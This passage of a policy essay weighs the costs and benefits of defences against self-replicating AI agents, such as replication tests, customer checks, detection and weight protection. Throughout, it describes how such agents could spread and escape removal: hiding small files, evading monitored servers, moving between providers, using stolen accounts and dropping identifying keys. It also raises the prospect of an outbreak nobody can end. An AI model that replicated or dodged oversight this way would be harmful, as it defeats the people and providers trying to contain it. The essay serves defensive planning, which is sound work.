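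A weight replicator has to transfer gigabytes of model weights for each new copy. Network operators could spot these transfers, so the faster it spreads, the harder it is to stay hidden, according to Anthropic researchers cited by TechRadar. A scaffold replicator doesn't have this problem because its files are small.

### Why the same measure costs more later

Cleaning up an outbreak costs more as it grows. If removing the worm cost $200 per machine, an invented figure, cleaning the 100 machines in the table would cost $20,000. A month later the bill would be about $390,000 with a seven-day doubling time and more than $19 million with a three-day one. The $20,000 clean-up is possible only if someone notices the outbreak while it is still at 100 machines, so detection is the precaution to pay for in advance.

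Some measures also do more damage to bystanders once they have become urgent. About six months before the Slammer worm was released, Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited. Within an hour of the release, many sites blocked the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that Slammer used. This disrupted little, because hardly anything important used that port, but it came too late to limit the spread. Moore and colleagues note that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web traffic, the blocking could have done more harm than the worm.

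Default passwords are also easier to fix before an outbreak than after one. The original Mirai malware broke into devices by trying a list of 62 usernames and passwords, mostly manufacturers' defaults. A manufacturer can give each device its own password in the factory. After an outbreak, it has to find the owners, and Antonakakis and colleagues point out that there is usually no public record of who owns such devices and no channel for contacting them.

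Preparing early can also create a weakness. Deutsche Telekom could repair its routers quickly because it had an automatic update system, but the botnet had got in through a flaw in that same system.

### Selection among copies

An outbreak may become harder to end as it goes on, because the copies that survive are the ones that are hardest to remove. Suppose a blocking method eliminates all of 100,000 agents except the 1% that can evade it. If the remaining 1,000 doubled weekly, there would be 100,000 again in about 47 days, and the method would hardly work against them.

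Scaffold replicators, whose text files change easily, might also pick up useful changes from other lines of copies. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, these agents, unlike animals, have no species boundaries and can combine freely. *The Next Ecology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a possible ecology of self-modifying programs that adapt faster than a lone human programmer. It predicts that large companies will cope better than the small software projects on which much of the internet depends.

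But eggsyntax thinks selection can improve agents only within the abilities of the underlying model. Michael Bailey, who also worked on the Mirai study, told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to change its behaviour the way some worms do, and that Anthropic didn't attempt this. That requirement seems too strict, since better notes alone raised the success rate in Anthropic's experiment. But notes that help with one router may be useless on the next, and an agent that edits its own instructions can also ruin them.

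Mirai's history gives mixed support to the idea of selection. After its author released the code, rival operators altered it, and their versions shut down one another's processes on infected devices. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separately run groups of control servers. The malware of one group evolved very rapidly, but that group ranked only 19th by traffic to its servers, while the busiest group's malware showed no evolution. But the version that reached the peak of 600,000 infected devices did so by adding a new way to break into them. People made all these changes, so the case can't show how well AI agents would make such changes by themselves.

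Many lines of copies would also die out by chance. If the number of new copies per agent varies at random around its average m (a Poisson distribution), an outbreak that starts from one agent has these chances of disappearing without any special effort to stop it:

| Average copies per agent, m | Chance that one agent's line dies out | Chance that ten agents' lines all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69% | 2.3% |
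| 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 20% | Almost zero |

Chance therefore offers real protection against a single agent that escapes from a laboratory, but not against a hobbyist who releases a thousand of them. A line that is dying out can still become dangerous if one of its copies changes in a way that raises m above 1. Each starting agent leads to an average of ten agents in all, including itself, when m is 0.9, but only two when m is 0.5. Lowering m further below 1 thus reduces the number of chances for such a change, even though the outbreak was going to end anyway.

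Police seized Emotet's servers, but it came back without needing to evolve. Another criminal group had a reason to restart it and reinstalled it using TrickBot, malware the group still had running on infected machines.

### From stolen computing to loss of control

Criminals already cause the mildest harms on the list, and some have begun to use agents to do it. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent whose instructions it had captured with a decoy AI server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the attackers designed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords, installing software that mines cryptocurrency and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned. The agent uses other people's AI models, so the victims pay for that use. The decoy didn't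 run the attackers' tools, so this is evidence of what they intended, not of what the agent achieved.

eggsyntax expects scaffold replicators to stay mostly at this level. Viruses don't threaten civilisation, the essay argues, but people pay for them in money, time and trust, and much of the money goes on defence. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told NDTV that the biggest current threat is people who use AI to improve their hacking, not AI systems that go rogue. That is a view about who would be responsible, and it doesn't put a ceiling on the damage. People were behind WannaCry and NotPetya as well.

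The next level is disruption of hospitals, ports or banks, which has happened several times without AI. Zhou and Freeman warn of botnets that resist attempts to take them down and break into data centres to grow faster, though The Korea Times notes that they didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Without data centres, such a botnet would have little computing power. One the size of Kimwolf would equal about 40 high-end GPUs, which would rent for about $1 million a year at $3 an hour each. It could still do great damage, because it would control 2 million internet connections and have devices inside many homes and small offices.

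The most severe harm in the range is a lasting loss of control, such as the persistent botnet across the entire internet that Amodei has warned of. The Korea Times reports that his warning raised eyebrows among security specialists. eggsyntax thinks even a "truly catastrophic" outcome is unlikely from scaffold replicators, though not from weight replicators.

The historical evidence is much stronger for the two lower levels than for the highest. The Conficker worm was never eliminated and was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade after its release, but by then it was mostly a nuisance. To do lasting serious harm, a population of agents would have to persist and remain capable of new attacks. No past worm has done both, though none could devise an attack by itself.

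### A low, a middle and a high value for L

For the invented monitoring service, which costs $50 million a year and removes 30% of the expected loss, three values of L cover most of this range:

| Invented case | L | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low: damage a little below WannaCry's cost to the English health service | $100 million | 167% |
| Middle: another NotPetya | $10 billion | 1.7% |
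| High: an outbreak that nobody can end | $500 billion | 0.03% |

The harm could reach the high value without a takeover. If an outbreak did $20 billion of damage every year indefinitely, and a government discounted future losses at 4% a year, the present value of the damage would be $20 billion divided by 0.04, or $500 billion.

The monitoring isn't worth buying at any probability in the low case, but in the high case it is if an outbreak is likelier than about once in 3,000 years. Someone who can't choose between the cases can take a weighted average. If an outbreak has a 60% chance of being the low case, 35% the middle case and 5% the high case, L is about $28.6 billion and the break-even probability is 0.58%.

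Almost nine-tenths of that average comes from the high case, which has the least evidence behind it. Monitoring by hosting providers might also achieve least in that case, because agents that have survived every other attempt to remove them have probably learned to avoid monitored servers. If the monitoring removed 30% of the loss in the low and middle cases and none in the high case, the break-even probability would be 4.7%, eight times as high. Anyone who justifies the monitoring by the danger of a permanent outbreak therefore has to explain how it would stop one.

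## Which preventive measures are cheap, and who pays for them?

Some precautions against replicating agents are cheap. The UK's security rules for household devices cost businesses about £22 million a year, and a government could probably spend less than that on testing whether AI models can replicate. Other measures are harder to price. The US government estimates that customer checks by hosting providers would cost anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $170 million a year, and several measures have no official estimate. Companies that pay for a precaution tend to get only a small part of the benefit, so they may skip measures that would be well worth their cost to society.

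### Regular replication tests

Running the same replication test on each important new model would show which models can now copy themselves, and with how much help. The tests cover both weight replicators and scaffold replicators but don't stop either, so their value depends on what people do with the results.

The best guide to the cost is the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models. CAISI has about $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would need $26 million, and one that could do everything the government has asked of it would need $84 million. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running the tests.

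That money would also pay for work on biological weapons, hacking and hidden flaws in foreign models, so only a fraction of it would go to replication. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so three people working only on replication would cost about $1 million a year, plus computing. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget and consulted organisations that do this kind of testing, so its total may be too high. Even if the total were only half of what is needed, a small replication team would still be cheap.

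Most of the engineering is done at the start, because a finished test can run for years before it needs a major update. Running it properly still takes skilled labour. IFP notes that testers have to try different scaffolds to find out what a model can do, and read long transcripts to see why it succeeded or failed. A government that paid only for the automatic part would get scores that are too low, and might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

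### Secure defaults on connected devices

The Mirai botnet spread by guessing default passwords. Since 29 April 2024, the UK regulations *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) have banned universal default passwords on internet-connected consumer products. They also require makers to give people a way to report security flaws and to state how long a product will receive security updates.

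These rules protect only against AI worms, and they may not even stop every simple break-in. The test devices in Anthropic's experiment had an open port, and a ban on bad passwords might not cover a device that requires no password.

The government first estimated, in DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), that the rules would cost businesses £23.9 million a year. DCMS, then the department for digital policy, also estimated a net benefit of £6.8 billion over ten years. Nearly all of that benefit came from assuming that the rules would halve the number of cybercrime incidents.

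The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an official watchdog that checks such assessments, had objected that there was little evidence for the assumed fall in attacks. In its revised assessment, the department dropped the benefit figure and calculated how many incidents the rules would have to prevent to pay for themselves. The rules had barely changed, but according to RPC's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023), the yearly cost was now £21.8 million, and the net benefit of £6.8 billion had become a net cost of £193 million. The officials knew the cost fairly well but had almost no idea of r, the fraction of the expected loss that the rules would remove. RPC rightly considered the new version more robust.

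£21.8 million is about $28 million at $1.30 to the pound. If we assume, purely for illustration, a 1% chance each year of an outbreak that does $20 billion of damage worldwide, the expected loss is $200 million a year. The rules would have to prevent 14% of that loss to justify their cost through this benefit alone. They almost certainly don't, because they cover only products sold in one country. They therefore have to be justified mainly by the ordinary cybercrime they prevent, with some protection against AI worms as a side benefit.

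The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering nearly all products with digital elements, including software sold on its own. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) puts the cost of compliance at up to €29 billion, about 2% of the turnover in these products, and the saving from fewer incidents at €180–290 billion a year. Even if the full cost recurred every year, one-sixth of the lower savings estimate would cover it.

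That margin is less reassuring because the evidence for the saving is limited. The Commission's own reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, called the draft's cost-benefit analysis incomplete in *Impact assessment / European cyber resilience act* (2022). They also asked how robust its figures were, especially any that came from a single source such as a trade association. The draft put secure product development at €13.1 billion, conformity assessment at €10.6 billion, and documentation and reporting at €7.8 billion. The last two, which are the costs of proving that a product is secure, made up more than half the total.

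Official estimates can also miss costs that appear later. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a survey of manufacturers under the UK rules, found that compliance was more complex, uncertain and costly than the manufacturers had expected. Many didn't know whether the rules covered products that connect to the internet only through another device, over Bluetooth.

Manufacturers pay first and pass at least part of the cost on to their customers. The measure's main weakness is that it applies only to new products. Owners often keep, sell or give away their old devices, so insecure ones can stay online for many years after the law changes.

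### Detection plans and false alarms

Two companies might notice a scaffold replicator. The hosting provider can see that a server contacts an inference provider day and night, or that one account keeps creating similar servers. The inference provider receives the text of the calls, so it could look for nearly identical instruction files from apparently unrelated accounts. Neither method works against a weight replicator on captured machines.

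There is no official estimate of what such detection plans would cost, but much of the cost would come from false alarms.

Take an invented hosting provider with a million accounts, ten of which belong to replicating agents. Its detector flags 95% of the replicators and wrongly flags 1% of all other accounts. One sweep gives these results on average:

| Invented example | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
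| Replicating agents | 10 | 9.5 |
| Everyone else | 999,990 | 10,000 |

The provider gets about 10,000 false alarms for 9 or 10 true ones, so a flagged account has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a replicator. The chance is this low even with a very good detector because innocent accounts far outnumber replicators.

If the provider shut down every flagged account, it would cut off 10,000 innocent customers to remove about ten agents. Having an employee review each account for 20 minutes instead would take more than 3,300 hours and cost about $167,000 at $50 an hour, which the provider could afford once a year. If the provider ran the detector every week and got a new set of false alarms each time, the reviews would cost $8.7 million a year.

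A more selective detector, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, would reduce false alarms to 100, and about one flagged account in twelve would be a replicator. The provider could get the same reduction by applying a second test with a 1% false-alarm rate to the accounts the first one flagged, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both flag any busy server that calls a language model, the second adds almost nothing.

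The detector's alarms become more reliable as an outbreak grows. With 10,000 replicators among the million accounts, about half of the flagged accounts would really be replicators. But an outbreak is easiest to end while there are only a few copies, when nearly every alarm is false. The sweep can also miss replicators. If the chances of catching each of the ten are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one escapes and can start copying itself again.

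Writing a response plan costs far less than continuous monitoring. A provider could decide now what would count as suspicious, who would investigate and when to block an account, but run the detector only if another company reports a replicator. This would avoid most of the false alarms, but the provider would depend on someone else to notice the replicator first.

### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check makes it harder for an agent to rent a server under a false name. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed such checks for cloud providers (Federal Register, 2024). Providers would have to collect identifying information from their customers, verify the identities of foreign customers, keep the records for two years and certify each year that their programme was up to date. The proposal aimed to make it harder for foreign hackers to use American servers and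 to help the police trace them.

The department estimated that the scheme would cost between $270,672 and $170.9 million a year, a more than 600-fold range. Suppose the checks removed 30% of the expected loss from a $20 billion outbreak, as in the invented monitoring example. They would break even if the annual chance of an outbreak was 0.0045% at the low cost, or 2.8% at the high cost. Whether the measure is worth buying could therefore depend only on where the cost falls within the official range, although people usually argue about the probability of an outbreak.

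The department expected an employee to take 20 minutes on average to identify, verify and record one customer. A provider with 100,000 foreign customers would need about 33,000 hours, or about 17 people working for a year. In the high estimate, updating the programme costs $72.8 million a year, compared with $71.5 million for implementing it.

An agent could still get past the checks by paying a person to open an account, stealing an account, or using a provider in a country without the rule. BobClaw, the agent that copied itself with its owner Alice's login, would also have passed, because Alice is a real customer. In that case, the check would only have given investigators someone to contact.

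Free accounts are another gap. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that several hosting companies give away small servers, so an agent may not need money to begin. The Commerce Department's proposal covers free trials, which would close the gap among American providers, but they would also have to check people who may never pay them.

Payment firms could carry out similar checks. A bank or card company might notice an account that buys only servers and model calls, and ask its holder for proof of identity. These checks work poorly if the agent uses cryptocurrency, and agents could also pay one another. There is no official estimate of what the checks would cost.

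Banks' experience with money laundering suggests that customer checks by hosting providers could become expensive. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large American banks, 19 banks said they spent about $2.4 billion a year and employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering checks and on complying with sanctions. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and reported about 640,000 cases of suspicious activity. Among the banks that kept count, the police and other agencies typically followed up about 4% of the reports. Hosting providers would probably also have to review many alerts for each useful report, but the banks' total spending is a poor guide to theirs because banks handle other people's money and have far more customers than most hosting providers.

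Providers may also expand their checks without any change in the law. The law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* compares the proposal to the rules for banks, because both require a programme suited to each business's risks. The Commerce Department could find a provider's programme inadequate even if it met every specific requirement. A cautious company would therefore do more than the rule lists, and the official estimate may leave out that extra work.

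### Identifiers for legitimate agents

False alarms would be less of a problem if an honest agent could prove who was responsible for it. An owner could register an agent and receive a secret cryptographic key. The agent would use the key to sign its requests, and a hosting provider could check the signature and look up the owner. If the agent misbehaved, the registry could cancel the key.

An identifier helps the provider decide which alarms to look at first, but it doesn't stop a replicator, which can go without one. If 90% of the innocent accounts in the false-alarm example had a verified owner, the provider could set those aside and reduce the false alarms from 10,000 to about 1,000. However, it would also set aside some replicators if they had stolen or copied a key.

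A scaffold replicator that copies all of its files also copies its key. The same identity would then be active on two servers that its owner hadn't registered, which is an unusually clear warning sign. A more careful agent would leave the key behind, but it would then lose the advantages of having one.

Agent owners and the companies that check the signatures would share the cost, for which there is no official estimate. The scheme also needs wide adoption. While only a few honest agents have identifiers, the lack of one is almost no evidence against an agent, and a provider that refused every unidentified agent would lose most of its honest customers.

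### Protection of model weights

A company can keep its model's weights from leaving by limiting which employees and programs can read them, isolating the machines that hold them, and capping how much data can leave. A cap works well because the files are so large that uploading them slowly takes days, giving the company time to notice.

This stops a weight replicator from stealing a closed model's weights, including its own. It has no effect on a scaffold replicator or on an agent that uses an open-weight model, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

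Protecting a model's weights also becomes less valuable over time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Protecting the weights of today's best model can keep criminals from running something as capable only until a cheaper open-weight model catches up. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that such measures need to be combined with others that reduce the harm once a capability has spread.

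There is no official cost figure for protecting weights. Developers pay for it themselves, and they have a good commercial reason to, because the weights are among their most valuable secrets. Self-interest therefore gives them a stronger incentive to take this precaution than the others. That incentive is still not enough on its own, because a developer whose weights are stolen loses its investment but does not bear all the harm the thief could do with them.

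### Rehearsed emergency plans

An emergency plan sets out who decides that an outbreak has begun, whom they call, and who has the authority to shut down servers. In a rehearsal, the people named in the plan work through an imaginary outbreak and find mistakes in the plan, such as wrong telephone numbers. The plan is the only measure here that could help against every kind of replicator, but it can't help until somebody has noticed one.

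*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found gaps at every stage of the response to such incidents. Governments and companies have not agreed on what counts as a loss of control or which warning signs matter. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Companies' published safety frameworks set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Containment may no longer work if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

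The lack of a threshold would probably do the most damage in a slow outbreak. A written rule might have forced OpenAI's engineers to stop the tests after the June 2026 alarm. Somani and colleagues recommend clear escalation rules, regular exercises and government channels for reporting incidents.

IFP describes how the government responded, without preparation, to the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models much better at hacking than their predecessors. The White House formed a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

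Such plans have no official cost figure, but the labour cost is easy to estimate. Suppose 50 people spend two days a year on a rehearsal, at $100 an hour. That costs $80,000. If the rehearsal reduced the damage from a $20 billion outbreak by 0.1%, it would save $20 million, so it would break even if the chance of such an outbreak were 0.4% a year. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a rehearsal needs very little effect to be worthwhile. It could still be worthless if nobody is willing to use the plan, or if the plan depends on shutting down servers in a country whose authorities don't respond.

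### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it works against | Cost | Who pays first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication tests | Nothing directly; they inform other measures | A small part of the $84 million a year that IFP proposes for CAISI | Taxpayers, AI developers | A weak scaffold gives false reassurance |
| Secure defaults | AI worms on household devices | UK: £21.8 million a year. EU: up to €29 billion, for nearly all digital products | Manufacturers | Old devices stay in use |
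| Detection plans | Mainly scaffold replicators | No official figure | Hosting and inference providers | False alarms; agents can move |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Agents that rent servers | US proposal: $0.27–170.9 million a year | Cloud providers | Real people's accounts pass |
| Customer checks on payments | Agents that need money | No official figure for agents | Payment firms | Cryptocurrency, free services |
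| Identifiers for legitimate agents | Nothing directly; they reduce false alarms | No official figure | Agent owners, providers | Useful only if most honest agents have one |
| Protection of model weights | Weight replicators that steal a closed model | No official figure | AI developers | No effect on open-weight models |
| Rehearsed emergency plans | Any replicator, once detected | No official figure; probably small | Governments, all of these companies | Need an early warning and a clear trigger |

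The costs in the table are not directly comparable because the EU and UK figures cover protection against all kinds of cybercrime. None of the official assessments estimates r for replicating agents.

### Why a company may not buy a measure that is worth its cost

DCMS explains the problem for household devices. When criminals hijack a camera and use it to attack a bank, neither the camera's maker nor its owner bears the loss. The camera often keeps working normally, so the owner may never find out. Buyers also can't easily see how secure a product is. In a survey that DCMS cites, 72% of people who didn't rank security among their main considerations said they expected it to be built in. A manufacturer that spends more on security therefore has trouble charging more for it.

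Hosting providers have a similar problem. Suppose ten providers split the invented $50 million monitoring bill equally, and each would bear 1% of the losses from a $20 billion outbreak. If all ten monitor, the expected loss falls by 30%, with each provider contributing 3 percentage points.

| Invented case: who decides | Cost per year | Own saving per outbreak | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
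| One provider alone | $5 million | $6 million | 83% |
| All ten providers together | $50 million | $600 million | 8.3% |
| Society as a whole | $50 million | $6 billion | 0.83% |

An industry agreement makes monitoring much more attractive to providers, because each then benefits from what the others do. But the providers together still bear only a tenth of the harm. If the yearly probability of an outbreak is between 0.83% and 8.3%, monitoring is worth the money for society but not for the industry, even if the providers cooperate perfectly. In that range, getting them to monitor takes a subsidy, a legal requirement, or liability for the damage.

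The example also overstates what one provider can achieve alone. It assumes that one provider's monitoring delivers a tenth of the joint benefit, but an agent that loses its server there can rent one somewhere else. If moving is easy, the least careful provider sets the level of protection for everyone, and one provider's effort achieves almost nothing. The Commerce Department gave a related reason when it refused to exempt small companies from its customer checks, saying that attackers who got access through even a few small providers could threaten the whole network.

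Monitoring still helps even if only most providers do it. A replicator has fewer servers to rent, probably at higher prices, and investigators have fewer places to look. But the providers that don't monitor matter out of proportion to their market share, and some of them will be in countries where the rule doesn't apply.

The burden also falls more heavily on small companies. The department estimated that the annual certification would take 8 to 24 hours. At 24 hours, that is about seven minutes per customer for a company with 200 customers, and under a tenth of a second for one with a million. i2Coalition (2024), an association of mostly small and medium-sized internet infrastructure companies, told the department that it had "grave concerns" about the proposal. The association has an obvious interest in objecting, but the arithmetic supports it on this point. The department did offer to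 let providers with a good programme against abuse apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

Fines can make it cheaper for a company to comply than to break the rules, even if it doesn't care about the harm to others. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a company that breaks the UK device rules could face a penalty of £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. For a manufacturer with £1 billion in revenue, a 1% yearly chance of a £40 million fine is an expected loss of £400,000 a year. DCMS counted 170 manufacturers in the UK, so even if they bore the whole £21.8 million a year, the average cost would be about £130,000 each.

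### What the law requires, and what experts think is feasible

Device makers have the clearest legal duties. The UK's rules already apply to them, and the EU's are arriving in stages. According to Deloitte's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the EU act has been in force since December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, and their remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027. The UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Impact Assessment* describes a plan that would also require companies that run other firms' computer systems to manage cyber risks and report incidents.

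American cloud providers don't appear to have a similar duty to check their customers. In February 2026 a public tracker still listed the 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2024), as a proposed rule with no final version. The proposal rested on two executive orders. The White House (2025) confirmed that President Trump had revoked one of them, but it kept in force the national emergency behind the other.

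Such rules might also become less effective. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens as a dangerous AI capability gets cheaper. More people find it worth acquiring, so the authorities have to watch more of them and may eventually be unable to keep up. Controls on access to cloud computing therefore help only for a limited time. Sytsma recommends using that time to build other defences and choosing enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly as the number of people to watch grows. By that standard, a check that takes an employee 20 minutes per customer is a poor choice unless providers can automate most of it.

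In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of legal measure over three rounds. The participants were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

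The panel met in January and February 2025, well before the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, and its members might be less pessimistic about new laws now. The panel also considered catastrophic harm from AI in general, so its doubts apply only loosely to a rule about passwords or a response plan at a hosting provider.

The UK's experience with devices is a reason to be wary of relying on voluntary standards. The government published a voluntary code of practice in 2018, and by 2021 only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow it. Tests of 253 products between 2019 and 2021 still found default passwords in about one in ten. DCMS estimated that a voluntary security label would bring a net benefit of £3.7 million over ten years, compared with the £6.8 billion it then claimed for mandatory rules. Both figures depend on its guess that secure devices halve the risk of cybercrime, but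 they differ mostly because it expected few manufacturers to volunteer.

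## Is it better to act now or to wait for more evidence?

If a precaution looks worth its cost today and can be dropped later, it is usually better to start now and gather evidence at the same time. Waiting makes more sense when set-up costs are large, because that money is lost if the danger turns out to be small. Decision-makers can also prepare a precaution now and start it only when a warning sign appears, but that works only if the sign comes early enough.

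### What evidence is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, showed in 1966 how to calculate the value of evidence before gathering it. This *value of information* is how much better a decision will turn out, on average, if someone answers a question first.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund the hypothetical monitoring service, which would cost $50 million a year and reduce the expected loss from a $20 billion outbreak by 30%. The government thinks the yearly probability of an outbreak is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%.

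| Invented case | Harm averted per year | Net result of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| p is 2% | $120 million | $70 million gain |
| p is 0.1% | $6 million | $44 million loss |
| Average of the two | $63 million | $13 million gain |

Without more evidence, the government should fund the monitoring, because doing so gains it $13 million a year on average. If a perfect test revealed the true probability, the government would pay for monitoring only if that probability were 2%. It would then gain $70 million half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $35 million a year. The test is therefore worth up to $35 million minus $13 million, or $22 million a year.

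Suppose, more realistically, that the test is right 80% of the time. If it points to 2%, monitoring has an expected gain of $47.2 million. If it points to 0.1%, monitoring has an expected loss of $21.2 million, so the government drops it. Averaged over both results, the gain is $23.6 million, which makes the test worth $10.6 million a year. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because monitoring would still have an expected gain of $1.6 million after a reassuring result, and the government would monitor regardless of the result.

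A small team running replication tests might cost $1 million a year plus computing, far less than $22 million. But those tests mostly measure whether agents can copy themselves, while the disagreement about p is now more about whether the copies would run out of money or be easy to remove. A government would learn more from testing how long agents survive on rented servers. Test results also go out of date. RepliBench's finding that no model posed a credible threat was about a year old when Palisade's agents began copying themselves between machines.

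Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. It didn't know what the job would cost or how low its rivals would bid, and knowing the lowest rival bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. With replicating agents, too, the probability may not be the best thing to investigate. Suppose the government were sure that p is 1.05% but thought the monitoring equally likely to remove 57% or 3% of the expected loss. Finding out which would again be worth about $22 million a year, and it would be much easier than finding out p. A hosting provider can put harmless imitations of replicating agents on its own servers and count how many its staff find, but nobody can run repeated outbreaks to measure how often they happen.

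### Monitoring while the test runs

A government can both test and act. Suppose the perfect test takes a year and its result holds for the following nine. The next table gives the average net gain over the ten years, without discounting and before subtracting the cost of the test.

| Invented plan | No set-up cost | Set-up cost of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for ten years, never test | $130 million | $30 million |
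| Monitor during the test, then keep or drop the monitoring | $328 million | $228 million |
| Test first, then monitor only if p is 2% | $315 million | $265 million |

With no set-up cost, monitoring during the test is the best plan, because it adds the first year's average gain of $13 million. With a set-up cost of $100 million, testing first is better, because the government gives up the $13 million but has an even chance of never paying the $100 million. The two plans are equally good at a set-up cost of $26 million.

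Starting monitoring immediately also produces evidence, such as how many innocent customers it flags. But if monitoring were expected to produce a net loss in its first year, the government should test first, even if the set-up were free. For example, if the two possible values of p were 1% and 0.1%, monitoring would lose $17 million a year on average.

### When a step can't be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, examined decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. Building permanently rules out preserving the land, while waiting keeps both choices open. If better information is coming, waiting has an extra benefit, called *option value*, that a simple comparison of average gains and losses leaves out.

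Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600, and building it today has an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price of its product has risen, it loses a year of sales, but its expected profit rises to $773 in today's money.

Option value is a reason to avoid steps that are hard to undo. People use it to argue for precautions, because an outbreak may be impossible to end, and against them, because the money spent may be impossible to recover.

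Delaying an outbreak can be worth much more if researchers might find a better defence in the meantime. The invented outbreak that nobody can end costs about $500 billion in today's money at a 4% discount rate. Suppose that without better defences such an outbreak is certain to start next year if it doesn't start this year. Preventing it this year then saves about $19 billion, because the damage is only postponed. If researchers have an even chance of finding, within the year, a defence that stops outbreaks from starting but can't end one, preventing it this year is worth about $260 billion, because there is an even chance of avoiding the damage altogether. If the monitoring still removed 30% of the loss, its break-even probability for this year would fall from about 0.9% to 0.06%.

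All these figures are invented. Almost all the difference comes from the hope of a better defence, so people who stress that an outbreak would be irreversible should say what they expect to learn in the meantime.

Precautions become hard to undo for more ordinary reasons. A manufacturer that has redesigned its products can't get the money back if the rule turns out to be pointless. A company that has paid to comply may even want to keep the rule, because it makes it harder for new companies to compete.

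Early rules are also often badly designed. In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, called for a thorough assessment of models every three months. According to the change log in the 2026 version, Anthropic found that this schedule led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones, and it changed the interval to six months in October 2024. Anthropic took about a year to correct its own policy, but a legislature might take much longer.

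### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Requiring identifiers for AI agents, for example, would be easiest before most businesses depend on agents, but nobody yet knows exactly what an identifier should prove. The answer may be obvious in a few years, but by then millions of agents may be running without identifiers.

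Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to detect and easy to correct. That favours a monitoring rule over a product standard, but it doesn't remove the dilemma, because the measures easiest to withdraw often change the technology least. For example, a hosting provider could switch off its monitoring in an afternoon, but the monitoring would do nothing about insecure cameras that people have already bought.

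### Preparing to act, and the case for waiting

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the ability to regulate before they decide whether to use it. They want governments to hire experts, collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, develop the capacity to test models before release, and write definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They argue for starting now mainly because institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence may have no means of acting on it. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost and the burden on AI companies to be negligible.

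The Center for a New American Security's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because protective measures take time to develop. It also warns against policies built solely on speculative fears, and recommends contingency plans that would let the government move quickly if a risk materialised. It adds that supporters of AI have their own reason to prepare, since a disaster could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

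Both arguments are convincing for cheap preparations such as a response plan or a small testing team. Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even marginally will be cost-justified. They are thinking of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, but even with stakes that high, a government has to choose between measures, and one that barely works can take money from a more effective one. Their list also includes mandatory testing of models, which would probably be more than a negligible burden on the companies involved.

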